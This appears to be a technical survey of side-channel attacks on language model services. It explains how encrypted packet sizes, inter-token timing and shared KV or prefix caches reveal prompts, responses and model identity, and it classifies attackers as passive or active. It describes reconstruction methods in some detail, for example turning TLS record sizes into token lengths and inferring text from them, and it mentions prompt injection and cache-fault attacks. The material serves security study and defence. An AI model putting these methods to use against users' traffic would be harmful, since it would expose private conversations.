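# Passive and Active Side-Channel Attacks on Language Model Services

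## How a language model service works and what encryption leaves visible

A side-channel attack on a language model service tries to learn what a user asked, or what the model answered, from traces such as the size of the service's messages, the pauses between them and the time before a reply begins. The attacker does not decrypt anything. Most of the published attacks date from 2024 or later, but cryptographers have long recovered secret keys from the power consumption, electromagnetic emissions and timing of chips, and network researchers have worked out which websites people visit over encrypted connections. Passive attackers of language model services only observe, while active attackers send inputs. Both exploit ordinary features of how providers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run their models, which this section explains by following a single request.

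### From prompt to response

Suppose a user types a question about a medical symptom into a chat application. The application sends the text (the prompt) to the provider's servers, where a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes one at a time. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a study of encrypted traffic from 28 commercially available models, uses an average of 4.52 characters per token, taken from two widely used tokenisers.

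The server then runs the whole prompt through the model in one pass, a stage called prefill. The server can process the prompt's tokens in parallel because it already has them all, but the work still grows with the length of the prompt. At the end of prefill, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server picks one as the first token of the response.

In the second stage, decode, the model produces the response one token at a time, basing each token on all the text so far. Carlini and Nasr (2024) explain in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* that the model must finish each token before starting the next, but can check several proposed tokens in little more time than it takes to produce one. Several methods of speeding up decode rely on this difference. In speculative decoding, for example, a process that uses less compute guesses several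 tokens and the main model checks them together.

The KV cache makes decode much faster. Each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the keys of earlier tokens and mixes in their values, giving more weight to closer matches. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the server stores them in the cache and computes new ones only for the newest token. Some services also keep the cache for later requests that begin with the same tokens (prefix caching), so one customer's request can shorten another customer's wait.

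Providers also process requests in batches. A graphics processor must read the model's billions of parameters from memory at each decode step, and reading them once for thirty users takes much less time than reading them thirty times. Batching also makes the speed of one user's response depend partly on what other users are doing at that moment.

Most services do not hold the response back until it is finished. They stream it: each token, or small group of tokens, leaves for the user's device as soon as it exists, wrapped in a short data message. Of the 28 models that McDonald and Bar Or measured in 2025, 21 sent about one token per message, while the two Gemini 1.5 Flash models sent about 55. Streaming makes a slow process tolerable, as the usual breakdown of delay shows. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on defending KV caches, gives it for a response of N tokens as

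total delay = TTFT + ITL₂ + ITL₃ + … + ITL_N

TTFT is the time to first token, the delay between sending the prompt and receiving the first piece of the response, and consists mostly of queueing and prefill. Each ITL is an inter-token time, the delay between one generated token and the next, and reflects the pace of decode. In a hypothetical but plausible example, a response of 200 tokens with a time to first token of 500 milliseconds and an inter-token time of 20 milliseconds takes about 4.5 seconds. Streaming lets the user start reading after half a second instead of waiting the full 4.5 seconds.

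Streaming also changes the network traffic. The service sends the response as a long series of small messages, each with its own size and departure time, rather than as one block with a single size and arrival time.

### What TLS hides

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, protects these messages between the user's device and the provider. When a connection opens, the two sides agree on a cipher and a shared secret key, and the server proves its identity with a certificate. TLS then packs the data into units called records and encrypts each one.

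The encryption conceals the content of a record and leaves its length almost untouched. McDonald and Bar Or write the relation as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a small constant. The reason lies in how modern ciphers work. AES, the most common of them, scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes, and older ways of using it rounded every message up to a whole number of blocks, which blurred the length a little. The mode now in general use, AES-GCM, employs AES only to generate a stream of random-looking bytes and combines that stream with the message byte by byte. A message of 103 bytes becomes 103 bytes of ciphertext. ChaCha20, the main alternative, works in the same way.

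In the current standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the encrypted part of a record is as long as the content plus any padding, one byte for the content type, and whatever the cipher adds. AES-GCM and ChaCha20 each add a 16-byte tag that lets the receiver detect tampering, so C is 17 without padding. The record's unencrypted header states the resulting length. If a service wraps each token in 100 bytes of fixed, uncompressed formatting, the word "cat" produces an encrypted record of 120 bytes and the word "hospital" one of 125, so anyone on the network path can see the five-letter difference.

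The TLS standard acknowledges that the protocol is open to attacks based on the length and timing of encrypted packets, and it has no specific defence against them. It does let a sender add zeros to any record before encrypting it, so an observer who sees only the final length cannot tell how much of it is padding. But padding is optional, and the standard leaves others to decide when and how much to pad. It warns that strong protection will probably reduce speed and use more bandwidth.

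That choice matters because adding a fixed amount of padding does not hide the size of the traffic. Jeliński (2022), in *TLS1.3 record padding*, pointed out that Java's TLS code was adding exactly 16 zeros to every record. This only raised C from 17 to 33, so an observer could subtract 33 instead. Rounding every record up to a multiple of some block size, an option in the widely used OpenSSL library, does give some records of different lengths the same size. Other software offered no padding. The TLS 1.3 code in the Linux kernel still lacked it in March 2026, when Mallawa (2026), in *net/tls_sw*, proposed adding padding of random length.

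### Who can see what

An internet provider carries every packet between its customers and the language model service. It can read each packet's destination address, which is usually enough to identify a particular service's traffic, and it can record each packet's time, size and direction. Until recently it could normally read the server's name as well, because the first message of a TLS connection carried that name unencrypted. The IETF's *RFC 9849 on TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (2026) specifies an extension that lets the two sides encrypt the name. The provider can still read the destination address and record packet sizes and times.

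The operator of a café's or an employer's Wi-Fi sees the same information for fewer people, and can usually tie it to a particular laptop or phone. An internet provider can often trace it only to the router that a whole household shares. Someone who doesn't run the network can also eavesdrop. According to Carlini and Nasr, a compromised router along the route or another device on the same wireless network is enough.

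A co-tenant is another customer whose requests run on the same serving system as the victim's. Co-tenants see none of the victim's packets, but they can measure the delay of their own responses. Those delays depend on hardware and stored results that the victim's requests also use. Timing variation that is noise to a network observer, such as the slowdown from a crowded batch, can therefore be the signal a co-tenant wants to measure.

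### Side channels and traces

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as size, timing or order, that depends on secret data. The text on the user's screen depends on the prompt, but it isn't a side channel because the service is designed to send it. Delays caused only by network conditions don't count either, since they are unintended but reveal nothing about the secret data.

The raw material of an attack over the network is a trace: the recorded sequence of packet sizes, directions and times of one exchange. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, write it as

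F = {(tᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)}, for i = 1 to n

with tᵢ the time of packet i relative to the start, sᵢ its size and dᵢ its direction. In their setting the observer has nothing else. It cannot decrypt or alter the traffic, and it has no foothold on the user's device or the provider's servers.

These limits separate side-channel attacks from three other ways of learning what somebody told a chatbot. An attacker who breaks the cipher can read the messages directly. So can one who compromises an endpoint, for example with spyware on the user's laptop, because the text is unencrypted there. An attacker who uses a manipulative prompt to make the model repeat confidential text receives the secret in the model's response. Side-channel attacks need different remedies, because a stronger cipher does not change the sizes of records and training a model to refuse manipulative prompts does not change its timing.

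Carlini and Nasr's formal definition of a timing attack makes the first of these points precise. A user flips a coin to decide whether to send a message that has a certain property, such as asking for medical advice, or one that does not. The model streams its response under encryption that the definition assumes to be perfect, so the attacker can learn only from the times of the messages. The attack succeeds if the attacker guesses correctly more than half of the time whether the user's message had the property.

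### Why these delays are easy to measure

Timing attacks on ordinary computers are considered delicate. The classic example depends on whether a piece of data is in the processor's fast memory, which changes the timing by about a microsecond or less, but packets crossing the internet commonly arrive a millisecond or more early or late for reasons unrelated to the secret.

An attacker can reduce the effect of noise by averaging repeated measurements. If the random variation in arrival times has standard deviation σ, the average of n independent measurements has standard deviation σ/√n. Reducing this to the size of the difference of interest, δ, takes about (σ/δ)² measurements. With one millisecond of noise, a difference of one microsecond requires about a million measurements, while a single measurement is enough for a difference of ten milliseconds.

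Language models are in the second situation because they are slow. Carlini and Nasr note that a model often takes fractions of a second to produce a single token, so any technique that adds or removes one decoding step shifts the next message by enough to notice across the network. A streamed response also supplies hundreds of these delays. Timing leaks information about the text only if the pace depends on the text, as it does when a server does less work on tokens that are easy to predict. Storing a model's parameters at lower precision, for instance, does not create such a leak because it speeds up every response alike. Queues and batches on the server add to the network's noise by shifting messages by milliseconds.

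### Website fingerprinting and the measures it left behind

Attackers usually infer the content of a trace by fingerprinting, which means matching it to labelled traces recorded beforehand. The method comes from research on identifying websites. The attacker visits a list of websites, records and labels the encrypted traffic from each visit, and trains a classifier to tell the sites apart. The attacker then records a victim's traffic and uses the classifier to find which labelled traces it most resembles. Fingerprinting works even against Tor, a network built for anonymity, and researchers have extended it to encrypted video streams and encrypted look-ups of web addresses.

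*I Know Why You Went to the Clinic*, a 2014 study, extended the method to individual pages. Its attack identified with 90% accuracy which page of a given HTTPS website a person was reading, enough to expose medical conditions and legal or financial affairs. The study also found that assumptions about caching and cookies could change the accuracy by as much as 17%. Pouryousef and colleagues point out that later work on real traffic has likewise found that laboratory results may not hold under realistic conditions.

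Language models complicate the method because they usually pick tokens partly at random. A web page is much the same on each visit, but one prompt can produce a different response, and so a different trace, every time. The attacker therefore has to learn a range of traces for each label. Carlini and Nasr sent each of their candidate prompts about 100 times to do this.

Most such experiments are closed-world tests, in which the true answer is always one of the options the attacker trained on. If a classifier is trained on the traffic of ten models and the victim is using one of them, random guessing is right 10% of the time and the classifier only has to pick the best match. Outside the laboratory, the victim may be using a model the classifier wasn't trained on, or streaming a film instead of using a language model. The attacker must also work out where one exchange ends and the next begins.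 Pouryousef and colleagues assume this step has already been done correctly.

Accuracy can be misleading when a classifier has to pick a few sensitive conversations out of many. If 10 of 1,000 conversations concern a topic that a government wants to monitor, a classifier might flag 20 conversations, 8 of which are about the topic. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Its recall, the share of true cases that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its accuracy is 98.6%, which is lower than the 99% that a classifier would score by never flagging anything.

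The attacker can raise precision by accepting lower recall, or the reverse. A stricter threshold might flag only 5 conversations, all of them correctly, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUPRC, summarizes the classifier's performance in one number. A perfect classifier scores 100%, while random guessing scores roughly the share of positive cases in the data, which is 1% in this example. McDonald and Bar Or compare their results with a chance level of 50%, which is correct only when half of the cases are positive.

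The rarity of the target matters just as much for precision. With recall r, a false-positive rate f (the share of innocent conversations that the classifier flags) and k innocent conversations for every target,

precision = r / (r + k·f)

A classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of almost 99% when target and innocent conversations are equally common. At 10,000 innocent conversations for each target, the ratio to which McDonald and Bar Or projected their own results, its precision falls below 1%, so more than 99 of every 100 conversations it flags are innocent. For at least half of its flags to be correct at that ratio and recall, it could flag no more than one innocent conversation in 12,500.

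## What separates a passive attacker from an active one

Carlini and Nasr consider a passive attacker and an active one. The passive attacker monitors the encrypted traffic between a user and a language model service without changing it, as a malicious internet provider could. The active attacker controls part of the text that the user's device sends to the model, but sees only the timing of the response. Many published attacks fit one of these descriptions. Attacks on caches shared by several customers fit neither, because the attacker sends its own prompts and doesn't observe or alter the victim's traffic. Researchers disagree about whether to call these attacks passive or active, and the answer affects what a provider might be able to detect.

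### Two attackers and one guessing game

A passive attacker only observes traffic, much as in website fingerprinting, while an active attacker also controls part of the query. Carlini and Nasr give the example of a company that offers a research tool built on another firm's language model. The company writes the template around each user's question and can make the user's device send several versions of the query. The question stays private on the device, so the company can learn about it only from how long the responses take. Carlini and Nasr compare this to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker sends crafted queries to a database and infers its contents from slight differences in its behaviour, without seeing any output.

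The example is narrow, since a company that writes an app can usually read what people type into it. Prompt injection is another way to add text to the victim's request. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) describes it as placing instructions in outside data that an application passes to its model. An attacker who hid text in a web page that the victim's assistant reads, and who could also time the responses, would fit Carlini and Nasr's description without running the app.

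Carlini and Nasr's guessing game, in which a coin flip decides whether the user's conversation has a certain property, also has a formal statement. The property is a predicate φ, which is either true or false of a conversation. It can be as narrow as "the message is exactly this sentence" or concern only the general topic. If the user and the model exchange messages m₁ to mₙ at times t₁ to tₙ, the attacker applies some method A to the times and succeeds if

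Pr[A(t₁, …, tₙ) = φ(m₁, …, mₙ)] > 1/2

This standard is easy to meet. An attacker who is right 51% of the time has shown that the timing leaks some information, but could do little with it against real users.

The game leaves out message sizes, which Carlini and Nasr themselves used to count the tokens in each message from Claude. For real services, the attacker's evidence should therefore be the whole trace F, not just the times.

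An active attacker makes a move before guessing. It chooses a text q, which the user's device joins to the secret prompt p. Carlini and Nasr express the aim as choosing q to maximise

| E[T(p‖q) when φ(p) is true] − E[T(p‖q) when φ(p) is false] |

where T is the response time, E is an average over possible prompts, and ‖ means that one text follows the other. An observer has to accept whatever difference the user's own words produce, while an active attacker can look for additions that widen it.

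The active attacker can also repeat the measurement. Suppose an attacker can guess correctly 60% of the time from one response. An observer who sees a single exchange is limited to that accuracy, but an attacker who makes the device send the same secret with 101 different additions and takes the majority guess would be right about 98% of the time if the errors were independent.

### Three kinds of active attacker

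Carlini and Nasr define an active attacker as one who alters the victim's request. Two other kinds of attacker also send their own inputs, and calling them active extends this definition.

Some attackers send their own requests to a system that still holds traces of the victim's request. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) studies services that reuse stored results across customers, as in prefix caching. The attacker times only the responses to its own requests, to see whether a stored result made them faster, and does not alter the victim's request.

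Song and colleagues consider two victims. One is a developer whose popular application runs on a confidential system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. The other is an ordinary user of a chatbot or document service. Such applications generally send all their users' requests to the model provider under one developer's key, so the provider may treat the attacker and the victim as the same customer.

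Other attackers work entirely in their own session and try to learn what a mechanism inside the service contains. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) studies one such attacker as well as a network observer. Some forms of speculative decoding take their guesses from a store of text. A malicious user can send crafted prompts and count the tokens each decoding step produces to learn when the store held a correct guess. This attack targets the provider's store and does not require another user's conversation to be in progress. Wei and colleagues credit Debenedetti and others with an earlier attack of this type, which used the number of tokens in a response to find rare strings in a tokeniser's vocabulary.

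The attackers differ in which exchange produces the trace they measure:

| Attacker | Exchange measured | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Passive observer | The victim's prompt p and its response | p or the response |
| Active, alters the victim's request | p‖q, the victim's prompt with the attacker's text added | p |
| Active, probes shared state | The attacker's prompt q, on a system whose state depends on p | p |
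| Active, probes a mechanism | The attacker's prompt q, on a system that uses secret data D | D |

In doubtful cases, an attacker is passive if the trace it measures would still exist, and be the same, even if it had put nothing into the system.

### Hard cases

Most network attacks rely on labelled traces for training, and the attacker often gets them by sending prompts from its own account to the same service the victim uses. Carlini and Nasr allow both of their attackers to do this, within a budget. Although the attacker interacts with the service, this training doesn't make an attack active, because it doesn't change the victim's trace.

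Training prompts do occupy space on the provider's servers, and a few might share a batch with the victim's request, but the attack doesn't depend on that. The attacker can finish training days or weeks before starting to listen. *Systematic Classification of Side-Channel Attacks* (Spreitzer, Moonsamy and colleagues, 2016), an older survey centred on mobile devices, likewise describes passive attacks as having a training phase, which may even take place on the victim's device, followed by an attack phase.

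*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who shares a server with the victim and has only an ordinary user's capabilities. The attacker doesn't control the server and knows only the tokeniser and the serving software's default rules for queuing requests and storing results. It sends well-formed prompts that contain guesses about another user's prompt, and the order in which the server answers them shows which guess matched. The attack is active because there would be no order to observe without the attacker's prompts. How ordinary those prompts look matters for detecting the attack but doesn't change whether it is active.

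An active attacker's requests don't have to contain a guess. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) reports that a customer's own inter-token times closely track how full the server's KV cache is, which depends on what everyone else is doing. A co-tenant could ask for a long story and measure only how quickly it arrives. The co-tenant would still be an active attacker, because generating the story takes up space in the same cache and produces the delays being measured.

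Some people run language models on their own computers to keep their data private, but the attacker may be another program on the same machine. In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) attack the table in which a model looks up the numerical form of each token. Their program clears parts of this table from the processor's cache, waits, and times how long each part takes to read. A fast read means the model has just fetched that part, which reveals the token.

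Gao and colleagues call the attack passive, meaning that it is stealthy, never sends the model a prompt and does not require studying the victim's system beforehand. But the program must clear parts of the table from the cache. Otherwise, a part that the model used once could stay there, and a fast read would not show whether the model had just used it again. Clearing also slows the model's next read. Because the program changes shared state to create its signal, it is an active attacker, even though its inputs are processor instructions rather than prompts.

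*Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same clearing technique to detect when a local program turns a token number back into text. The attacker fills a small cache with their own data beforehand, then checks at that moment which of it the victim has pushed out. The attacker also sends prompts to the local model to learn which cache pattern goes with which text. The attack is active because the attacker clears and fills the caches; the prompts are training and would not make it active.

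An attacker can share a machine with the victim and still be passive. The attacker in *Shape and Substance* (2026) is also an unprivileged program on the victim's device, where a model is analysing images. It infers an image's geometry from how long the model runs, and gets clues to the image's content from the processor's counts of cache misses. Any running program disturbs a computer slightly, but this attack is passive because its signals don't depend on that disturbance.

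*LLMmap* (2024) identifies which language model an application uses by sending it carefully chosen questions and passing the answers to a trained classifier. Sending the questions makes the attacker active, but the answers are the application's intended output, so LLMmap is not a side-channel attack. Spreitzer and colleagues likewise exclude from side-channel attacks one that reads Wi-Fi network names in messages that phones broadcast unencrypted.

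A side-channel attack can have the same goal. Pouryousef and colleagues contrast LLMmap with *LLMs Have Rhythm*, an attack that identifies the model from inter-token times in encrypted traffic. An observer using this method is passive and exploits a side channel. Whether an attacker is active is therefore a separate question from whether it uses a side channel.

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction among ways of fingerprinting a model. It calls fingerprinting active when one can submit queries and read the answers, passive when one sees outputs but does not control the queries, and blind when one sees only the effects of the model's actions.

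One method labelled passive is partly active. It uses decoy servers to work out which model and software are driving an automated intruder, and it is called passive because the defender cannot query the intruder's model directly. But the decoys demand written records before releasing fake credentials, and some stall a request to see how long the intruder's software will wait. That waiting time would not exist without the stall, so this part of the method is active by the test above.

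### Other ways of drawing the line

The distinction between passive and active attackers comes from work on smart cards, where a passive attacker measured a card's power consumption and an active one interfered with the card. In hardware research, an active attacker has usually made the device malfunction, then either bypassed its protection or learned something from its abnormal behaviour. Spreitzer and colleagues list brief power cuts, electromagnetic pulses, lasers and extreme temperatures among the active methods.

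Attackers of language model services rarely need to make the system malfunction. A server that answers a co-tenant sooner because it has stored the right prefix is working as designed, so an attack that exploits this timing looks passive under the older usage. Spreitzer and colleagues had the same difficulty classifying attacks on processor caches. They label these attacks "active/passive" because the attacker can slow down the victim's program but introduces no fault into its computation.

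Three of their other examples help to locate the boundary:

- Some operating systems merge identical pages of memory. An attacker can store an image from a popular website and keep writing to that memory. An unusually slow write shows that the system had merged the attacker's copy with one in another program, and so that the user is probably viewing the site. Spreitzer and colleagues class this as passive. It becomes active under the definition used here, because the attacker's copy enters shared state.
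- An internet provider can delay a Tor user's requests so that the responses no longer overlap, which makes the websites easier to identify. Spreitzer and colleagues call this active, and so does the definition used here. The provider adds no text, but it changes the victim's exchange, so it belongs with attackers who alter the victim's request. Carlini and Nasr's observer may monitor traffic but not modify it.
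- Rowhammer attacks access memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring cells. They are active on either definition, but the flipped bits are faults, not signals.

Wang and colleagues use such a fault to corrupt the table that records which stored results belong to which request on a language model server, so that one customer's response can draw on another customer's conversation. This is not a side-channel attack, because the attacker can read the stolen information in the response itself.

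Their paper also gives the definition that most directly competes with the one used here. They call an attack passive if it leaves the victim's input, the model and the cached state unchanged, and active if it manipulates inputs or the KV cache. Under this definition, reading packet sizes and probing shared caches are both passive. The active attacks are prompt injection, planting false cache entries, and inducing faults.

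That distinction suits a paper about corrupting a model's answers, because a user whose prompt leaks through a shared cache still gets the right response. But it fits the cache attacks poorly, even by its own standard. Song and colleagues send batches of irrelevant requests to clear stored results from the cache, where their earlier guesses would otherwise interfere with later ones. They also warn that an attacker's requests can push out the victim's data. The attacks by Song and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues are therefore active under the definition used here, as is InputSnatch, a cache-timing attack by Zheng and others. Wang and colleagues list all three as passive.

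*Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts side-channel attacks on chatbots by signal rather than by attacker. Its categories are inference timing, cache timing and "keylogging", its term for inferring text from the sizes and timing of packets. This helps in choosing defences, since padding a message hides its size but not its delay. It is less useful to a provider trying to work out who might be attacking. For example, both of Carlini and Nasr's attackers measure inference timing, but one only observes while the other rewrites the victim's request.

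Du and colleagues write that attackers can extract private information passively, often without the user or the service noticing. That is true of attackers who observe packets, but those who time a shared cache have to send prompts. Du and colleagues also describe the keylogging attack that Weiss and others published in 2024 as recovering what the user typed, whereas Wei and colleagues describe it as reconstructing the model's responses.

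*LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), a framework for testing privacy, sorts attacks by where the attacker observes the system. It has separate categories for caches and timing, for the shape of network traffic, and for records of which specialised parts of a model handle each token. It puts patterns of accepted guesses in speculative decoding under caches and timing, although Wei and colleagues' observer reads them from network packet sizes.

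*SparSEEty* (2026) instead classifies attacks by the attacker's access. It distinguishes attacks through a public interface, attacks from a program on the same machine, and attacks on confidential serving, in which the victim does not trust the computer that hosts the model. It also says that earlier attacks needed either query access to the model or a copy of its weights. These requirements do not match the division into passive and active attacks. An observer who wants labelled traces needs a source for them, and someone with a copy of the weights could produce some of them without contacting the provider.

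### What a provider's logs can show

A passive attacker sends no requests while observing a victim, so the provider's logs record the victim's exchange exactly as they would have without the attack. The provider therefore cannot use its logs to rule out eavesdropping. The logs may contain prompts the attacker sent to collect training data, but under another account and perhaps from weeks earlier. Hundreds of copies of the same few prompts might look odd, but they could equally come from a developer running tests, and they do not identify a victim.

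An attacker who probes a shared cache has to send requests that leave a record, sometimes a great many. Song and colleagues needed an average of about 111 queries to recover each token of a system prompt. At that rate, a 50-token prompt would take more than 5,500 queries, many with the same beginning, and a provider that looked for this pattern could find it. An attacker who already knows most of the prompt needs far fewer. Wu and colleagues recovered a user's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests in total when they knew the template around those details. A provider running a busy service could easily miss 60 ordinary-looking requests.

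When an attacker alters the victim's requests, the logs attribute them to the wrong person because they come from the victim's device or through the application's account. The provider sees one customer asking many variants of the same question. When a user probes a mechanism such as a datastore, the requests are logged under that user's own name, but no victim is likely to complain.

An attack can be active without appearing in a provider's logs. Gao and colleagues' program sends no prompts, and the model it spies on runs on the victim's own computer. Any evidence would be in the machine's cache activity, which few users monitor. Calling an attack active means only that the attacker has done something to the system that somebody could in principle notice.

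The distinction also limits which remedies can work. A provider can restrict an active attacker's requests or keep those requests from reaching other customers' stored results. Neither measure affects a passive attacker, who only observes traffic. To defend against that attacker, the provider has to change the traffic.

### The main attacks by attacker, signal and secret

The table below sorts the main side-channel attacks by these definitions. It includes two network attacks that Pouryousef and colleagues summarise. NetEcho reconstructs prompts and responses by matching traces to text, and AgentPrint studies traffic between users and AI agents. "Network path" means the ability to record a victim's encrypted packets, and "account" means an ordinary user's access to the service.

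| Attack | Attacker | Access needed | Signal | Secret | Target system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and others' 2024 attack | Passive | Network path | Packet sizes | Response text | Streaming services |
| McDonald and Bar Or | Passive | Network path | Packet sizes and times | Topic of the prompt | Commercial streaming services |
| Carlini and Nasr, observer | Passive | Network path | Packet times, sometimes sizes | Topic, language or choice of prompt | Open-source servers, ChatGPT, Claude |
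| Wei and colleagues, observer | Passive | Network path | Packet sizes | Choice of prompt | Servers with speculative decoding |
| *LLMs Have Rhythm* | Passive | Network path | Inter-token times | Identity of the model | Language model services |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Passive | Network path | Packet sizes, directions and times | Model, type of prompt or agents' task | Self-hosted models and teams of agents |
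| NetEcho | Passive | Network path | Encrypted traffic patterns | Prompts and responses | Language model services |
| AgentPrint | Passive | Network path | Encrypted traffic patterns | Agent, activity and user attributes | AI agents |
| *Shape and Substance* | Passive | Program on the victim's device | Run time and cache-miss counts | Geometry and content of an image | Local vision-language models |
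| Carlini and Nasr, active attacker | Active, alters the request | Control of part of the prompt, view of timing | Response times | Rest of the prompt | Open-source servers |
| Song and colleagues | Active, shared state | Account | Time to first token | System prompts and other users' prompts | Services with shared caches |
| Wu and colleagues | Active, shared state | Account | Order of responses | Other users' prompts | SGLang serving software |
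| InputSnatch | Active, shared state | Account | Response times | Other users' prompts | vLLM and GPTCache software |
| Gao and colleagues | Active, shared state | Program on the victim's device | Cache read times | Prompts and responses | Local models |
| Weiss and colleagues | Active, shared state | Program on the victim's device | Cache read times | Responses | Local models |
| Wei and colleagues, malicious user | Active, mechanism | Account | Tokens per decoding step | Contents of a datastore | Speculative decoding with retrieval |
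| Debenedetti and others | Active, mechanism | Account | Number of output tokens | Rare strings in the vocabulary | Services' tokenisers |

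## Inferring text and user attributes from response sizes and lengths

A passive observer can try to measure how many characters each token in a response has, how many tokens there are, and how long the whole response takes. People call any of these the "length" of a response, but they are measured differently and reveal different amounts of information.

The list of token lengths reveals the most, since anyone who has it can also calculate the token count and the total length of the text. The token count is a single number, and the total time gives only an estimate of it, which is poor if the attacker misjudges the server's speed. In the earlier example, a response of 200 tokens took 4.5 seconds. If the server had slowed from 20 to 25 milliseconds per token, the same 4.5 seconds would correspond to only about 160 tokens.

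Total time is the hardest of the three to hide. An observer can see token lengths only when a service streams its response in small pieces, but generating a response takes time even when the service sends it all at once.

### From packet sizes to token lengths

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Was Your Prompt?* that token lengths were visible in the encrypted traffic of most AI assistants. Of the fifteen services they list, they found ten vulnerable, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude, and suspected that three more were. At the time, these services did not pad or compress tokens before encrypting them.

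Take an invented response, "Your knee may need rest.", from a service that sends one token per message. As in the earlier example of "cat" and "hospital", each record contains 100 bytes of formatting and 17 bytes that encryption adds. Subtracting 117 from each record leaves the length of the token:

| Token | Your | knee | may | need | rest | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record size in bytes | 121 | 122 | 121 | 122 | 122 | 118 |
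| Token length | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

"Knee" counts as five characters because tokenisers usually attach the preceding space to a word. Punctuation usually has no preceding space, so a one-character token is almost certainly a punctuation mark, which helps an attacker find where sentences end. Some services, including ChatGPT, put the whole response so far into every message. An attacker can get the same list of token lengths from these services by subtracting the size of each message from the size of the next.

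"Your boss may call back." and "This bank has good fees." both have the pattern 4, 5, 4, 5, 5, 1, so the pattern does not identify the sentence. Weiss and colleagues count at least 880 four-letter and 905 five-letter English nouns, so a sentence with one blank for each length has almost 800,000 grammatical completions.

Token lengths therefore only rule sentences out. To choose among those that remain, the attacker has to know what an assistant is likely to write. If P(R) is the probability that the assistant writes sentence R, then for any R that fits the observed lengths T,

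P(R | T) = P(R) / (the sum of P(R′) over every sentence R′ that fits T)

Suppose only the three sentences above fit, and the assistant writes the ones about the knee, the boss and the bank in the ratio 6:3:1. The best guess is the knee, which is right with probability 6/10. When that guess is wrong, the attacker has a fluent sentence about the wrong subject and can't detect the mistake from its wording.

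### Guessing the sentence

Weiss and colleagues estimated these probabilities by fine-tuning T5, a language model suited to tasks such as translation, to translate lists of token lengths into English. They trained it on text from about 570,000 conversations on general questions, which other researchers had generated with GPT-4 Turbo, and tested it on 10,000 responses.

The attack splits each response at its punctuation into segments of roughly a sentence. One model guesses the first segment. A second model guesses each later segment, using the guess for the previous segment as context. Each model produces several candidates and keeps the one it assigns the highest probability.

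The attack depends heavily on assistants giving formulaic responses. GPT-4 tended to answer a request for a recipe with "Certainly! Here's a simple and classic recipe for", and many of its openings repeated the user's question. When Weiss and colleagues trained the attack model on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's responses, its success rate on first segments was about 5% rather than 53%. When they asked GPT-4 itself to infer the text from the lengths, it succeeded on 0.07%.

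A guess counts as successful here if its similarity to the true sentence is above 0.5. To measure similarity, a separate model turns both into lists of numbers and computes their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the meanings match and close to 0 when they are unrelated. To justify the threshold, Weiss and colleagues had 100 people judge whether reconstructions of 50 sentences captured the content or topic of the originals. Most people thought they did when the score was above about 0.5.

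The abstract, which later papers often cite, reports that the attack accurately reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%. These figures cover only the first segment of each response, with 27% of first segments scoring above 0.9 and 53% above 0.5. The preprint that Weiss and colleagues released in March 2024 reported 29% and 55%. For the final version, they removed test questions that closely resembled questions in the training data, which probably explains the small drop.

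Recovering the exact wording was much rarer. The table gives the final version's results. Its last three rows cover only first segments and use network traffic captured at times of day when the services did little extra grouping.

| Test | Every character correct | Similarity above 0.9 | Similarity above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 responses, first segment | 12.9% | 27.1% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4 responses, all segments | 1.1% | 8.8% | 38.0% |
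| ChatGPT in a browser | 3.7% | 15.6% | 38.2% |
| OpenAI's API, tokens sent in pairs | 0.6% | 5.1% | 17.7% |
| Copilot in a browser | 0.5% | 17.4% | 40.9% |

The share of exact matches halves when the count includes the first two segments instead of only the first, and falls to about a third of its original value with three. This suggests that nearly all exact matches are first segments, where the assistant's wording is most predictable.

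A guess that scores above 0.9 usually keeps the meaning and changes a word or two, such as "potential" for "important". Guesses nearer to 0.5 can miss what an eavesdropper most wants to know. In the sentence "Alcohol consumption can have a harmful effect on liver function", the attack guessed "sleep patterns" instead of "liver function" and scored 0.66. Where another sentence said that certain foods help with "mental focus and productivity", the attack guessed "weight loss and inflammation" and scored 0.53. Both guesses counted as successes. In each case, the attacker would have learned that the user was asking about health but would have been wrong about the specific concern.

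The attack's success rate also fell from 53% to 28% on topics outside the training data. But models trained only on GPT-4's responses worked against Copilot, even though Copilot's first message hid the lengths of the first two tokens.

The attack targets the response. A prompt normally travels as one message, so its size reveals only its total length, and the attacker has to infer the question from the answer. Du and colleagues therefore describe the attack inaccurately when they say it recovers what the user typed. Weiss and colleagues reported the leak to the vendors in February 2024. Most fixed it within a month, although four, including Anthropic and Perplexity, did not reply.

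### Token counts that reveal a language

An attacker who can't see individual tokens may still learn something private from how many there are. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) studies two tasks where this is possible. In translation, the token count depends on the target language, and in classification, it depends on the answer. The paper assumes the attacker knows which task the application performs and can use the application to collect training data.

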